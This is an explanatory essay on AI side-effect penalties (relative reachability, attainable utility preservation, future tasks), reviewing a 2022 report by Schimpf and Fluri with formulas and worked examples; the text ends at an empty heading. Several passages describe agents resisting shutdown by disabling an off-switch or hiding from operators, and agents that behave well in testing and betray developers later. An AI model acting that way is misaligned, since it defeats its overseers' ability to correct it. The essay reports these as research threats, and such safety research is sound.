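# Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization: the 2022 report by Fabian Schimpf and Lukas Fluri

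## What is the 2022 report, and which methods does it judge?

Negative side effect minimization is a branch of AI safety research. In this literature, a side effect is a change an AI agent makes to its environment while pursuing its goal that its task did not call for, and it is negative when people would object to it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning, gives the standard example. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the designers reward the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over.

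Amodei and colleagues pointed out that even if the designers subtract reward for a broken vase, nobody may be able to list and penalize every other harm the robot could do in a room, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging a wall. They also gave two reasons to look for a general remedy. Side effects are similar across tasks, since knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot is painting or cleaning. They also tend to be bad, because the present arrangement of the world partly reflects what people want.

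Several such remedies existed by 2022. In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri (2022) call them side-effect minimization methods and ask what it would take to use them outside the small simulated grids on which their inventors had tested them. The two posted their report on 6 May 2022 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites for AI safety research. Both were taking part in the sixth AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work on a research question. The camp lists the report as a blog post by a team called "Semantic Side-Effect Minimisation". The report grew out of months of discussion, and Schimpf and Fluri wrote that they expected to be partly wrong.

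Fabian Schimpf studied aerospace engineering at the University of Stuttgart and worked on autonomous soaring and asteroid exploration before turning to machine learning full time, according to Schimpf's *About Me*. Lukas Fluri was at ETH Zurich a year after the report. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for logical contradictions in the output of chess engines and language models whose individual answers people cannot easily verify.

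### Why penalize change in general?

Schimpf and Fluri argue that the universe has practically infinitely many states, and that people can attach accurate values to only a small share of them. A state whose value nobody has worked out, or that the designers ignored, can turn out to be catastrophic, and an agent that pursues reward without limit may reach a state its designers forgot to consider. They conclude that designers need blanket statements, which are rules that assign some value to the whole world at once rather than item by item. A penalty on closing off options is one such rule.

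The argument depends mostly on its premise about values. A learned value function can score states it wasn't trained on by generalizing from those it was, and if it generalized well enough, the number of states would matter much less. Schimpf and Fluri anticipate this objection and reply that even with value learning (inferring what people want from evidence about them), correct values for an almost infinite number of states would be very hard to get. They offer this as an intuition, without further support. The argument also shows that designers need some blanket rule, but gives no reason for that rule to favour leaving things as they are. The reason has to come from Amodei and colleagues, who held that the environment is already fairly good by human standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good.

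Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, had earlier objected to rules of this sort. Armstrong called existing methods too "syntactic" because their formulas encode an instruction not to move too far from some default but contain nothing about what people care about. Armstrong wanted a more "semantic" approach, in which the agent works out which side effects are undesirable and to what extent.

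Two toy problems illustrate the difference. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent should reach its own goal without touching the dish. In the other, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent should take the vase off and leave it off. The scenes are nearly identical, since each has an object on a belt and something irreversible at the end. They differ because people want to eat the sushi they order and don't want their vases smashed. Armstrong suggested that an agent might learn this by observing what usually happens in many simulated environments where life goes tolerably well. Armstrong expected the first agents of this type to be far too conservative.

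The camp team's name probably comes from this distinction. Schimpf and Fluri do not explain the name, but they thank Armstrong for feedback on their drafts and recommend "semantic understanding of actions and impact" as a direction for research. The three methods they judge are all syntactic in Armstrong's sense.

### Baselines and deviation measures

All three methods assume a Markov decision process (MDP), the usual mathematical model of an agent's situation. An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, probabilities for where each action leads, a reward function $r$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later reward count for less. At every time step, the agent sees the full state, acts, and collects a reward. The value function gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from a state, and the Q-value $Q(s,a)$ gives the same total if the agent first takes action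 $a$ in state $s$. The action $\varnothing$ is to do nothing.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the design of a penalty into two choices. The baseline is the default course of events with which the agent's effects are compared, and the deviation measure $d$ is the formula that turns the difference between the actual state $s_t$ and the baseline state $s'_t$ into a number. The agent then receives

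$$r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}),$$

which is the task reward minus the weighted deviation. The weight $\lambda$ (their paper has $\beta$) settles how much side effects count against the task.

Krakovna and colleagues use the example of making an omelette to explain why they penalize side effects instead of banning them outright, which would be simpler. An agent that must never do anything irreversible cannot break eggs, even when its owner wants an omelette. With a penalty, the agent can still make the omelette, because the large reward can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs. It would still avoid walking through a vase to save a few seconds, because the time saved cannot outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

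The agent's starting state works as a baseline only as long as nothing else changes the world. Once the customer eats the sushi, that state can never be restored, and the agent is penalized. The agent therefore has a reason to take the dish away before the customer can eat it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, meaning that the agent departs from the default for a reason other than its task.

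The initial baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode. It removes the agent's incentive to grab the sushi, because the customer eats in that imagined world too. But if the agent's task is to rescue the vase from the belt, its actions lead to a different state from the baseline, where the vase breaks. If the deviation measure penalizes this difference, the agent keeps receiving a penalty at every step after the rescue. It can end the penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

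*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to deal with this. It compares the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing from the previous time step onward, so the agent is penalized once for each action and gains nothing by undoing it. However, the comparison can miss delayed harm unless the designers add rollouts, which simulate what follows if a given policy runs forward from each state.

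### The three methods

Relative reachability penalizes the agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been under the baseline. Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$: the expected value of $\gamma_r^{N}$, where $N$ is the number of steps the best policy needs to get from one to the other and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of its own. With $\gamma_r=1$ this is simply the probability of ever arriving. The deviation measure of Krakovna and colleagues is

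$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

The maximum with zero means that only losses of reachability count. When $\gamma_r$ is below 1, a state loses reachability even if it only takes longer to reach. For example, if $\gamma_r=0.9$ and an action increases the distance to a state from three steps to five, the state's reachability drops from 0.729 to about 0.590, although the agent can still get there.

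Averaging over all states fixes a problem with an older measure, which depended only on whether the agent could still return to the baseline state. Any irreversible act raised that measure to its maximum of 1, so an agent that had broken one vase received no further penalty for breaking another ninety-nine.

Schimpf and Fluri give the same formula as the original paper, but their explanation of it in words is slightly off. They say the agent is penalized if the average reachability of all states has gone down. The formula takes the maximum inside the sum, so a gain in one state's reachability cannot offset a loss in another's.

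Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the reachability of states with the ability to earn rewards. Turner and colleagues think of reward design as a repeated game in which the designers write a reward function, watch the agent, and correct their mistakes. Correction only helps if the agent can still do the right thing afterwards. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment, fixing its reward function does not undo the damage. Since the designers do not yet know the correct reward, the agent should protect its ability to earn many different ones, in the hope that the correct one depends on much the same things. DeepMind's safety researchers similarly write in *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* that it may be hard to guarantee that an agent pursues the right goal, and more feasible to keep that goal attainable.

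The designers therefore supply a set of $N$ auxiliary rewards $r_1,\dots,r_N$, which can even be random, and the penalty is

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_{r_i}(s,a)-Q_{r_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}Q_{r_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Schimpf and Fluri divide the penalty by the number of auxiliary rewards $N$, much as Krakovna and colleagues do when they restate the method. In the original paper, Turner and colleagues instead divide it by the total the agent could earn after doing nothing. If a designer doubles every auxiliary reward, the averaged penalty therefore doubles, while the original penalty stays the same.

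The absolute value bars mean that AUP penalizes gains as well as losses in what the agent can earn. Turner and colleagues included gains because of shutdown, even though nobody minds if an agent becomes better able to do the right thing. Suppose the agent predicts that its operators will switch it off unless it acts. Hiding from them or disabling the switch increases what it can earn compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would let it resist correction without penalty.

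The future tasks method works with a bonus. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reasoned that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place, and nobody can put flowers in a broken vase. The agent receives its task reward plus

$$\lambda\, D(s_t)\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i}V_i^*(s_t,s'_t),$$

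where each future task $i$ is to reach one particular goal state, all goal states are equally likely, and $D$ equals 1 when the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ before that. To compute $V_i^*$, the method imagines two agents heading for the same goal, one from the actual state and one from the baseline state. The reward arrives only when both have got there, so whichever is slower sets the pace. If nothing in the environment is random, $V_i^*(s_t,s'_t)$ is just the smaller of the two agents' separate values. Getting somewhere faster than the baseline agent earns nothing extra, while getting there more slowly costs something.

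Only losses count here too, and Krakovna and colleagues show that in this non-random case the bonus creates the same incentives as the relative reachability penalty. But the 2020 paper uses a different baseline, the initial one, because the stepwise baseline can leave an agent with no reason to undo harm it has already set in motion. Schimpf and Fluri reproduce the formula and the baseline correctly.

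### A worked example

In the example of the robot and the vase, suppose that ten goal states are reachable by default, and that the robot can reach four of them only while the vase is whole. Suppose also that there is no discounting and that the task ends with the step in question, so $D=1$.

If the robot breaks the vase, the reachability of four states falls from 1 to 0, so the relative reachability penalty is $4/10=0.4$. The future-task bonus, before weighting, falls from 1.0 to 0.6, also a loss of 0.4. The AUP example uses two auxiliary rewards. One depends on the vase, and its Q-value falls from 0.9 to 0. The other does not, and its Q-value stays at 0.9. The average change is $(0.9+0)/2=0.45$. With the divisor that Turner and colleagues use, the penalty is $0.9/1.8=0.5$.

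Whether the robot goes around the vase now depends on $\lambda$ and on how much the shortcut is worth. Suppose the shortcut saves time worth 0.1 in task reward. With $\lambda=0.1$, relative reachability subtracts 0.04, so the robot still gains 0.06 by smashing the vase. With $\lambda=1$, it subtracts 0.4, so the robot would lose 0.3 by smashing the vase and takes the detour.

| Method | Cost of the broken vase before weighting | Weight $\lambda$ above which the detour pays |
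|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Future tasks | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| AUP, averaged over rewards | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| AUP, as in the original paper | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Setting $\lambda$ high by default can stop the agent from doing useful work. If using eggs for an omelette also incurs a penalty of 0.4 under relative reachability, and the omelette is worth 1, the agent cooks only when $\lambda$ is below 2.5. Any $\lambda$ between 0.25 and 2.5 produces the right behavior in both cases, but a designer who does not know the numbers in advance has to find that range by trial. Krakovna and colleagues did so in 2020 by choosing the highest $\lambda$ at which the agent could still complete its task.

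These figures illustrate Armstrong's complaint. Breaking an heirloom gets the same penalty as breaking a jam jar if both make the same four states unreachable, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

A different action shows how the methods treat gains. Suppose the operators will now switch the robot off by default, which would reduce both auxiliary Q-values to 0, and the robot keeps them at 0.9 by disabling the switch. Relative reachability gives no penalty, because the robot has lost nothing compared with the baseline. The future tasks method gives neither a penalty nor a reward. Averaged AUP gives a penalty of 0.9, twice the penalty for the vase, provided the comparison looks far enough ahead to include the shutdown.

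### The three requirements

Schimpf and Fluri argue that a method must meet three requirements, among others, before anyone uses it in the real world. It should provide safety guarantees before the agent first acts there, along with a description of the settings in which it works and the side effects it prevents. It must work under partial observability, where the agent's observations do not reveal the full state of the world, and in chaotic systems such as the weather, where tiny measurement errors grow quickly. It must also not prevent every high-impact action, because an aligned AI may sometimes have to intervene drastically, for instance to stop someone from building a dangerous rival.

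Schimpf and Fluri conclude that relative reachability, AUP and future tasks each fall short of the full set. They rely on argument alone, and say they had run no experiments but would turn to them if the ideas proved to have merit. They say that about ten approaches to the problem exist, including learning from human feedback and inverse reinforcement learning (working out a reward function from observed behaviour), and that they picked these three because they seemed to represent the state of the art. They expected the result to carry over to the rest. However, the three methods are closely related. AUP generalizes relative reachability under certain conditions, as Krakovna and colleagues noted in a later version of their 2018 paper, and the future tasks method creates the same incentives as relative reachability when nothing is random. A fault common to all three is therefore only weak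 evidence that a method that learns from people which effects they mind would share it.

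## Must a method be shown safe before it first acts in the real world?

Schimpf and Fluri want guarantees before deployment because they think an agent's first contact with the real world could do irreparable harm. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can. Whoever builds an AGI will eventually let it act. An AGI sealed in a computer, or allowed only to answer questions, still has limited contact with the world.

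Schimpf and Fluri argue that no development environment can fully prepare an agent for its first contact with the real world. A simulation always leaves something out, and the agent may be able to learn some skills only in the real world. It might also behave well in testing and betray its developers later. Even during a simple task, an agent can do great harm, as when a robot fetching coffee tramples a small child in its way. They conclude that a fully functional side-effect minimization strategy has to be in place at first contact.

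Schimpf and Fluri argue that trying out earlier versions of a method does not remove the risk of first contact with the real world. If an earlier version could take the same actions, the same risk arises when that version first acts, since even a simple agent could do the same damage. If the earlier version could do less, its record does not cover what the new one can do.

### Does the conclusion follow?

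If contact with the real world is certain, preparation is incomplete and the possible harm is severe, it follows only that something must limit the harm from the first step. A side-effect minimization method could do this, but so could limits on the agent's actions or a supervisor who can step in. For example, a coffee robot with weak motors and a low top speed will not trample anyone, even if its reward is badly designed.

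The reply about earlier versions has a similar gap. It shows that every extension of an agent's powers is new in some respect, but not that every extension is equally dangerous. If developers give a well-tested robot one new tool, the main thing they haven't tested is what the robot can do with that tool.

The reply is more convincing for an agent that behaves well only while it is weak, because its good record is little evidence of how it will behave at the next step. However, a side-effect penalty would not help much against such an agent, because the penalty is part of the reward, and an agent that only pretends to pursue its reward has no reason to respect the penalty. Limits may also fail against a very capable agent, which could persuade people to do what it cannot do itself. The stronger conclusion is therefore more plausible for the systems Schimpf and Fluri worry about than for a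 household robot.

Their second premise also makes their own requirement hard to meet. If no development environment can fully prepare an agent for its task, none can fully prepare a side-effect penalty that the agent has to learn, so simulator tests could never satisfy the requirement. A proof from explicit assumptions could, but people would still have to check that the assumptions hold in the real world.

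### The warm-up problem

All three methods depend on numbers the agent does not have at the start. Relative reachability needs the reachability of each state, AUP needs the Q-values of its auxiliary rewards, and the future tasks method needs the value of each future task. The agent learns these by exploring during what Schimpf and Fluri call a warm-up period.

If an AUP agent without a model of its environment starts with every Q-value estimated at zero, every action looks the same to it as doing nothing. It therefore gets no larger penalty for smashing a vase than for walking around it. The estimates begin to differ only after the agent has smashed the vase and learned how little reward it can get afterwards.

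The agent could do this in a simulator, but the values it learns may not carry over to the real world. If it learns in the real world instead, nothing protects the vase while it is learning.

The original experiments show how long a warm-up can take. Turner and colleagues let their agent move at random for 4,000 episodes of up to 20 steps each, then had it move at random a fifth of the time for another 2,000 episodes. Krakovna and colleagues ran most of their future-task agents for 50,000 episodes or more, gradually reducing the share of random actions from 100% to zero. They counted side effects only in the last 1,000 episodes, after exploration had stopped.

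Schimpf and Fluri are right that the three methods cannot by themselves protect anyone when an agent first acts in the real world, but their inventors did not design them to. Turner and colleagues wrote that they were concerned with the consequences of the optimal policy, which an agent follows once it has finished learning. Krakovna and colleagues treated safe exploration (avoiding harm during training) as a separate problem from removing the incentive to do harm, and suggested combining methods for the two.

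### What the gridworld tests found

Schimpf and Fluri also think the evidence for the methods is too limited, since most of it comes from a few small gridworlds, which are simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. By then, Turner and others had also tried AUP in SafeLife, a much larger simulated environment.

Turner and colleagues used five boards, each testing one kind of behaviour. The agent has to reach a goal without pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner on the first board, and without bumping into a person pacing back and forth on the second. The third tests whether it lets its operators switch it off. The fourth tests whether it rescues a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back, and the fifth tests whether it stops a pallet on its way to a person. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing its task. If it caused the side effect, the experimenters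 subtracted 2 from its score without showing it the penalty.

AUP passed all five tests when it had a perfect model of the board and could plan nine steps ahead. Without a model, it failed the off-switch test because it compared only one step at a time and the shutdown came later. An ordinary learning agent passed only the vase and pallet tests.

Relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests. Turner and colleagues attributed this to its baseline and to its ignoring gains, and expected it to pass all five tests if it used AUP's choices for both. The results are therefore better evidence about these design choices than about whether it is better to preserve reachability or auxiliary rewards.

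Krakovna and colleagues tested the future tasks method on the sushi belt, a board with a vase in the way, and a board where the agent has to push a box aside without trapping it in a corner. They also used two versions of Soko-coin, in which the agent collects coins and boxes stand in its way. They compared the method with a simpler bonus for being able to return to the starting state. The table shows the average number of interferences per episode for Sushi and the average number of side effects per episode for the other boards.

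| Agent's bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks without a baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with a baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with a baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

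The return-to-start bonus fails on the Box and Soko-coin boards because the tasks require irreversible moves, so the agent loses the bonus however carefully it moves the boxes. The exact version of the future tasks method with a baseline makes no mistakes, but it ran out of memory on a board with three boxes. The neural network that approximates it could handle this board but still caused about one side effect per episode, so approximation made the method less reliable even in gridworlds.

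The future tasks method has some theoretical support, although Schimpf and Fluri write that the evidence for it is only empirical. Krakovna and colleagues proved that if nothing in the environment is random, no policy can collect more of the bonus than the baseline policy does, so the bonus alone never gives the agent a reason to interfere. The proof covers the agent's incentives only when the values are correct, which means it does not apply during the warm-up.

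### What AUP's guarantees cover

Schimpf and Fluri give AUP partial credit for two theoretical results. The first is a theorem by Turner and colleagues that the Q-values an AUP agent learns converge with probability one, meaning that they eventually settle on fixed values. In the proof, standard Q-learning finds the correct Q-values for each auxiliary reward in the limit, so the penalty calculated from them also converges. The reward minus the penalty therefore converges too, and so does Q-learning on that combined reward.

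The theorem only describes the limit. A sequence can take any values for its first million steps and still converge, so the theorem puts no bound on the damage the agent does along the way. It also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, including the harmful ones. This is possible in a gridworld because the board resets after each episode, but a robot that has broken the only vase cannot go back and try something else. Convergence shows that the agent has learned the correct values for the reward and penalty its designers gave it, but not that its final behaviour is safe.

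The other result concerns how to set the weight $\lambda$ on the penalty. It comes from a forum post by Alexander Turner, who writes as TurnTrout. TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, considers an agent that chooses the plan $a$ with the highest value of

$$u(a)-\frac{I(a)}{R},$$

where $u$ is the plan's usefulness on a scale from 0 to 1, $I$ is its impact, and $R=1/\lambda$ sets how much impact the designers tolerate. When $R$ is very small, the agent picks one of the plans with the least impact, such as doing nothing. As the designers raise $R$, plans with more impact become worth choosing. A more useful plan $a'$ with more impact overtakes plan $a$ once

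$$R>\frac{I(a')-I(a)}{u(a')-u(a)}.$$

Suppose acceptable plans have an impact of at most 1, catastrophic plans have an impact of at least 10, and the best acceptable plan is 0.3 more useful than the worst. TurnTrout's theorem then guarantees that the agent will choose an acceptable plan by $R=1/0.3\approx 3.3$, and won't choose a catastrophic one before $R=10/1=10$. Designers who start with a high penalty weight $\lambda$ and lower it will therefore see acceptable behaviour by $\lambda=0.3$, and are safe from catastrophe until $\lambda=0.1$. If they lower it in small enough steps, they can find a good setting without knowing every plan the agent might consider.

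The guarantee holds only if the starting value of $R$ is safe. TurnTrout suggests starting from the impact of making a single paperclip. The guarantee also assumes a measure that gives every catastrophe a high impact, and TurnTrout acknowledges that designers would have to estimate the ratio between catastrophic and acceptable impacts informally. An AUP agent's measure consists of the Q-values it learns during the warm-up, so the guarantee applies only after the warm-up.

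Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, doubt that designers can rely on lowering the penalty until the agent does something useful. There may be no stable range of penalties in which the agent is both safe and effective. Designers may also fail to notice that they have left that range, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that the designers do not. TurnTrout's theorem resolves the first problem if the ratio of impacts is large, but the second problem is a reason to distrust any estimate of that ratio.

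Naiff and Goel's review also explains why a trustworthy measure of impact is hard to find. They give the example of a self-driving car entering a curve, where doing nothing means crashing, so inaction is not a safe default. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) had already described the baseline, the deviation measure and the strength of the penalty as difficult to choose in practice.

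To show how an impact measure could fail, they borrow an example from Stuart Armstrong. An AI works out that its actions have nudged the Earth slightly and that this will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact is measured by the amount of mass moved, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. Catastrophes would then not have ten times the impact of acceptable plans, so the theorem would offer no protection. AUP avoids this mistake because it measures what the agent can achieve, but its designers would still need evidence that every catastrophe scores high.

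Naiff and Goel add that an agent judges impact with its own model of the world, so its idea of low impact may drift away from people's as the model changes. This matters especially when an agent first acts in the real world, because it is likely to learn a great deal that its simulator left out.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers another way to set $\lambda$. It replaces AUP's Q-values with scores of any kind and adjusts $\lambda$ while the agent is running, using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques for controlling error rates. This bounds the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, and the bound holds after a finite number of steps. Such a guarantee is closer to what Schimpf and Fluri asked for than convergence in the limit is. However, a low long-run rate still allows a catastrophe early on.

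### What problem do the methods solve?

Schimpf and Fluri called for more theory, and some appeared a month later in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022). The paper starts from the lack of agreement among researchers about which problem the penalties were supposed to solve. It describes a game between a person who knows the true reward and an assistant who does not. The assistant has only a probability distribution $\mathcal D$ over the possible rewards until the person reveals the true one.

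If the chance of learning the true reward is $p$ at every step, the assistant does best before that moment by maximizing

$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\bar R(s)+p\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V_R^*(s)\big],$$

with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. Here $\bar R$ is the average of the possible rewards, and $V_R^*(s)$ is the most the assistant could earn from state $s$ if $R$ turned out to be the true one. The assistant therefore balances its best guess about the task against its ability to do well at whatever it is told later.

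The weight on side effects therefore reflects how soon designers expect to correct the agent. The sooner they expect to do so, the more the agent should protect its options. In an equivalent version that compares each state with a baseline, lost options have a weight of $p/(1-p)$, which is about 0.11 when $p=0.1$ and 1 when $p=0.5$.

The formula rewards the assistant for gaining options, whereas AUP penalizes such gains. This is harmless in the game because the correction arrives whatever the assistant does. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that a real agent might use its additional power to prevent the correction.

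They also scored AUP by this standard on the crate and pacing-person boards, revealing the true reward at step 10. Over 1,000 random rewards, AUP did better than an ordinary agent in 780 cases on the crate board but in only 493 on the pacing-person board, and they could not explain the difference. They had not derived AUP or any other existing method as a solution to the game. They added that a formal description of how an agent should weigh its options is not a method for training an AI to do so.

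### Learning without an unsafe warm-up

Schimpf and Fluri suggest studying what an agent could learn if it knew it was in a training environment, like a pilot who can crash safely in a flight simulator. But if a mistake in the set-up connected the agent to real systems, its belief that it was only practising would make it more dangerous, because it would take risks it would otherwise avoid.

They also ask for methods that need no warm-up. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) comes close to this by letting the agent ask a mentor instead of trying dangerous actions itself. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes that probability. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through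 all $T$ steps without a catastrophe, minus its own.

The agent follows a policy it has learned from the mentor's answers, but asks for help whenever the situation is too far from any in which the mentor took the action it is considering. At first everything is unfamiliar, so it begins by asking. This works under two main assumptions:

- What the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The loss of safety is at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations.
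- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn by standard methods.

The second assumption is necessary in some form. Plaut and colleagues proved that without it, any agent that asks less and less often is almost bound to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. With both assumptions, and two actions to choose from, the expected regret and the expected number of questions are at most of the order of

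$$\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\log T \quad\text{and}\quad T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\Big(\frac{d}{\sigma}\log T+D^n\Big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, $d$ measures the complexity of the class of policies, $\sigma$ reflects how unpredictable the situations are, and $D$ is the greatest distance between any two situations. As $T$ grows, the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks both go to zero. Unlike AUP's convergence theorem, this bound covers every step from the first, so it limits the harm done during learning.

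The agent has to ask many questions. Taking only the power of $T$ into account, it asks about 100,000 in a million steps if one dimension describes its situation, and about 720,000 if ten dimensions do.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the approach to MDPs in which some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the environment. They proved that an agent can eventually earn nearly as much reward per step as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. They explained that the agent needs help because, if one of two untried actions leads to lasting high reward and the other to lasting low reward, it cannot work out which to choose, however cautious it is.

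This work meets much of the first requirement without measuring side effects, which supports the weaker reading of Schimpf and Fluri's argument: supervision can bound the harm when an agent first acts in the real world. But the guarantee depends on the mentor, because an agent whose mentor cannot tell which actions are safe learns to be about as dangerous as the mentor would be. The agent must also recognize when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues consider this easier than fully describing what makes situations alike, but still far from trivial.

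## Can these methods work when the world is only partly observed?

An agent cannot recognize danger that it does not see. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and locked onto it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) uses the case to show how a simple task can go wrong when an agent's picture of the world is incomplete.

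Schimpf and Fluri require a method to work under partial observability and in chaotic systems. They argue that an agent has to predict future states to judge an action, because people care about delayed effects, such as the debris left in orbit after someone shoots down a satellite. Outside games like chess, however, almost no system can be fully observed, and predictions based on incomplete information drift away from what happens. Better instruments have limited benefit, because in a chaotic system like the weather, tiny measurement errors spoil a forecast within days. They conclude that even an agent with perfect human values would cause side effects it did not foresee.

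That conclusion is sound, but it is also a problem for side-effect penalties, because the agent calculates its penalty with the same model of the world that it uses to plan. If the model contains no vase behind the curtain, the penalty for walking through the curtain is zero. A penalty can make an agent more careful about things it knows to be uncertain, but it can't supply missing knowledge. The requirement is reasonable if it means that a method must handle probabilities well, but no method could meet it if it means ruling out all surprises.

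### Rollouts and growing errors

Schimpf and Fluri give the example of a robot that drops a vase from a skyscraper, where the vase takes a few seconds to fall and break. One step after the robot lets go, the vase is still whole. When the vase hits the ground, it would have broken even if the robot had done nothing since the previous step. A stepwise comparison therefore misses the harm unless a rollout runs long enough to include the impact.

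A standard toy example of how quickly a rollout can go wrong in a chaotic system is the logistic map,

$$x_{t+1}=4x_t(1-x_t),$$

which turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next. On average, an error in $x$ doubles at each step. An error of one in a million grows about a thousandfold in 10 steps and a millionfold in 20, by which time it is as large as the whole range of $x$. For example, the starting values 0.3 and 0.300001 lead to 0.0434 and 0.0430 after 10 steps, but to 0.94 and 0.03 after 20. Measuring a thousand times more precisely delays this by only about 10 steps.

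This is why Schimpf and Fluri think the future tasks method fares worst. It simulates inaction from the start of the episode, so at step 100 of a system like this one, its baseline has been meaningless for about 80 steps. Relative reachability and AUP restart the simulation from the previous step. If the agent can measure the current state to one part in a million, a 10-step rollout is off by only about a thousandth. This advantage disappears if the delayed effect is more than 20 steps away.

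Schimpf and Fluri also criticize relative reachability and the future tasks method for requiring full observation of the state, and say relative reachability is hard to scale beyond gridworlds. They are less critical of AUP, and say it should work wherever an agent can learn a value function, which doesn't require full observability.

The concession applies to more than AUP, because reachability is also a value function, for a reward that the agent gets when it arrives at a particular state. An agent that sees only part of the world could learn such values for arriving at things it can observe. The greater difficulty is the number of values it would have to learn.

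### Does a penalty need exact predictions?

Schimpf and Fluri write that accumulating uncertainty makes rollouts "impossible to compute properly". This is true if the aim is to predict the exact state of a chaotic system. But a penalty may need only the average loss of options, which can be predictable even when the exact state is not. For example, the logistic map spends about a fifth of its time above 0.9 from almost any starting value. Someone who measures the starting value slightly inexactly cannot predict whether $x$ will be above 0.9 at step 50, but they can predict that the chance is about 20%.

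Suppose $x$ is the strength of the wind at a window, and a vase on the sill falls if $x$ is above 0.9 at step 50. A robot crosses the room and disturbs the air by one part in a million. By step 50, the wind is unrelated to what it would have been if the robot had stood still. If the robot simulates each case once and compares the results, the vase has a chance of about $0.2\times0.8=0.16$ of falling only in the run where the robot moved. Relative reachability would treat this as a loss that the robot caused. AUP would also penalize the robot if the vase fell only in the run where it stood still, so the chance of a penalty is about 0.32. If the robot instead compares the probability that the vase falls in each case, both are about 0.2 and the penalty is zero, as it should be, because crossing the room did not make the vase more likely to fall.

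A year before the report, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans suggested comparing probabilities, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They took the idea from a 2017 paper by Armstrong and Levinstein, and knew of no method that used it. They also described how chaos undermines both the initial and the stepwise baseline. Even walking leads to a very different state from standing still, so the agent gets a large penalty for anything it does, and does nothing. If the designers reduce $\lambda$ until the agent moves, the penalty may no longer prevent real harm, because it is about the same for a hurricane as for any other change in the weather.

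Lindner and colleagues add that the problem with penalizing every difference gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting, because it foresees more of the harmless ones. Such a penalty would fail even without the poor predictions that Schimpf and Fluri worry about.

An average penalty can be the same for a small chance of disaster and a certain small loss. If losing every option has a penalty of 1, a one-in-a-thousand chance of that adds 0.001 to the average, the same as certainly losing a thousandth of them. The probabilities also have to come from a good model, and averaging over many simulations does not help if they all leave out the same thing.

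Detecting some delayed effects doesn't require rollouts. Once the robot drops the vase from the top of the skyscraper, it can no longer save it, so the correct Q-value of any reward that depends on the vase falls immediately. Rollouts matter when the agent could still prevent the harm. Suppose an agent opens a front door, and the wind will later knock over a vase inside. The agent can still close the door, so opening it barely lowers these Q-values. Without rollouts, if the agent then stands still as the baseline prescribes, it gets no penalty when the vase breaks.

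Rollouts can also mislead for reasons unrelated to chaos. AUP's rollouts simulate the agent taking one action and then doing nothing, so, as Lindner and colleagues point out, an agent considering a jump can't account for its landing. They suggest simulating the agent's own policy instead.

### AUP in SafeLife

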